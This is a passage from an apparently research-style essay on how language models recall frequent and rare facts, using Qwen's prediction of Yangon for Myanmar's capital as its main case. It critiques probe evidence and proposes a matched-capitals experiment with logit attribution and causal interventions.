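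Huang and colleagues also state that intermediate layers don't retain the right name, and cite linear probes as support. These probes were simple classifiers that distinguished correct answers from wrong ones moderately well (0.77 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which doesn't test whether the layers contain the right name. The study's counts also need some caution, since one table gives 1,366 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, while the figures by dataset add up to 1,630.

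### Yangon instead of Naypyidaw

The blog post *X-raying a Transformer Forward Pass* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, given "The capital of Myanmar is", predicted "Yang", the first piece of Yangon, with a probability of 0.9999. Yangon was the capital until 2006 and, according to the post, appears far more often in training data than Naypyidaw, the current capital.

All the other tokens share the remaining 0.0001, so "Yang" must lead the first token of Naypyidaw by at least $\ln(0.9999/0.0001) \approx 9.2$ logits. A boost that raised all capitals by a few logits could not close that gap, and it might raise Yangon as well.

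The post attributes the failure to attention delivering the wrong context. As evidence, it compares attention weights, summed over all heads and layers, for this prompt and for "The capital of France is Paris. Paris is a". The second prompt calls for a different kind of answer, so the differences could have many causes. The post also counts attention to "Myanmar" as unexpected, although the model needs that word to find the right capital.

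Several explanations remain possible. The early layers may bring up Yangon and not Naypyidaw at the word "Myanmar", or they may bring up both and an attention head may favour Yangon. A late MLP could also add much more to Yangon's score than to Naypyidaw's. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) notes that other researchers have described a "law of knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses less frequent related facts. This describes the outcome well but leaves open which component produces it, and whether the model lowers Naypyidaw's score or only raises Yangon's.

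Naypyidaw is hard to retrieve partly because it is rare and partly because Yangon is a competing answer. Yangon is a large city and the former capital, so old documents directly call it the capital. A rare capital without such a competing answer might be much easier to retrieve.

### An experiment on matched capitals

To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers would need to compare frequent and rare capitals that are otherwise as similar as possible. OLMo would be a good model for this, because researchers can count how often a country and its capital occur together in the training text. They should also count the country and the capital separately, since a rare country, a rare capital and a rare pairing could each disrupt a different step of retrieval.

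Every prompt would use the same wording, with only the country changed. Each rare capital would be paired with a frequent one that has the same number of tokens and a first token that begins no other capital. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) similarly tested grammar with common and rare words, matching items to within one token. Models still did worse with rare words, so splitting rare words into more tokens didn't explain the decline. It is unknown whether the same holds for facts.

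The test should compare the correct capital with several wrong answers: another city in the same country, two frequently mentioned foreign capitals and two rarely mentioned ones. It should analyze the same-country city separately, because well-known countries with rarely mentioned capitals often have a more famous city, as Myanmar does. Averaging over all the wrong answers would mix the effect of that city with the effect of rarity.

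For the direct measure, let $c(s)$ be the output of a head or MLP at the last position for country $s$, and $\bar{c}$ its average over all the countries, with the frequent and rare groups weighted equally. The component's country-specific support for the right capital is

$$S_c(s) = \frac{1}{|R_s|}\sum_{r \in R_s} \frac{(w_{o} - w_r)\cdot\big(c(s) - \bar{c}\big)}{\rho_s}$$

where $w_o$ is the right capital's unembedding row, $R_s$ the set of rivals with rows $w_r$, and $\rho_s$ the final normalisation scale. Subtracting $\bar{c}$ removes any preference for rare or frequent names that the component has on every prompt. That preference matters too, so the researchers should report what $\bar{c}$ adds to rare capitals, to frequent capitals and to the average token. This would show whether the late MLPs generally favour less familiar names, as the high scores of Niger and Burkina Faso in Pythia-2.8B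 might suggest.

The causal measures would test whether these contributions matter. One intervention would block the last position from attending to the country and measure how far the correct capital's centred logit falls. Measuring $S_c$ again for the late MLPs under this block would show whether their support depends on the heads' output. Another intervention would swap a late MLP's output between the two prompts in a matched pair, in both directions. The results should be in logits, because a real effect would be easy to miss in probabilities. When a model gives Yangon a probability of 0.9999, lowering its logit by 2 reduces the probability only to about 0.9993.

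| Result for rare capitals, relative to frequent ones | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Heads and late MLPs both give less country-specific support, in similar proportion | The same route, working more weakly |
| Heads give less, and late MLPs give more even when the heads write nothing toward the capital | A larger role for lookup in the late MLPs |
| Late MLPs raise rare capitals more, but equally on every country's prompt | A general adjustment for frequency |
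| The capital is readable at the country's name, but heads don't raise it | A failure to select the answer |

The same prompts could show what the plateau neurons do. If fixing the neurons' activations at their averages reduces Naypyidaw's lead over other rare capitals on the Myanmar prompt, the neurons carry information about Myanmar. If it lowers all rare capitals equally, they adjust for frequency.

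Researchers should run the tests on wrong answers as well as correct ones, so that the rare group doesn't contain only the easiest facts. Comparing correct answers in both groups would show whether successful recall works the same way, and examining the errors would show where recall fails.

The main practical limit is that the world has fewer than 200 capitals. Strict matching might leave only a few dozen pairs, which could easily produce another inconclusive p-value. OLMo's saved checkpoints would partly help, because researchers could track the same capital as its appearances in the training data accumulate. This keeps the name and its tokens fixed, although the rest of the model improves over the same period. To claim that the model retrieves rare and frequent capitals by the same route, researchers would also need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and then show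 that the data rule it out.
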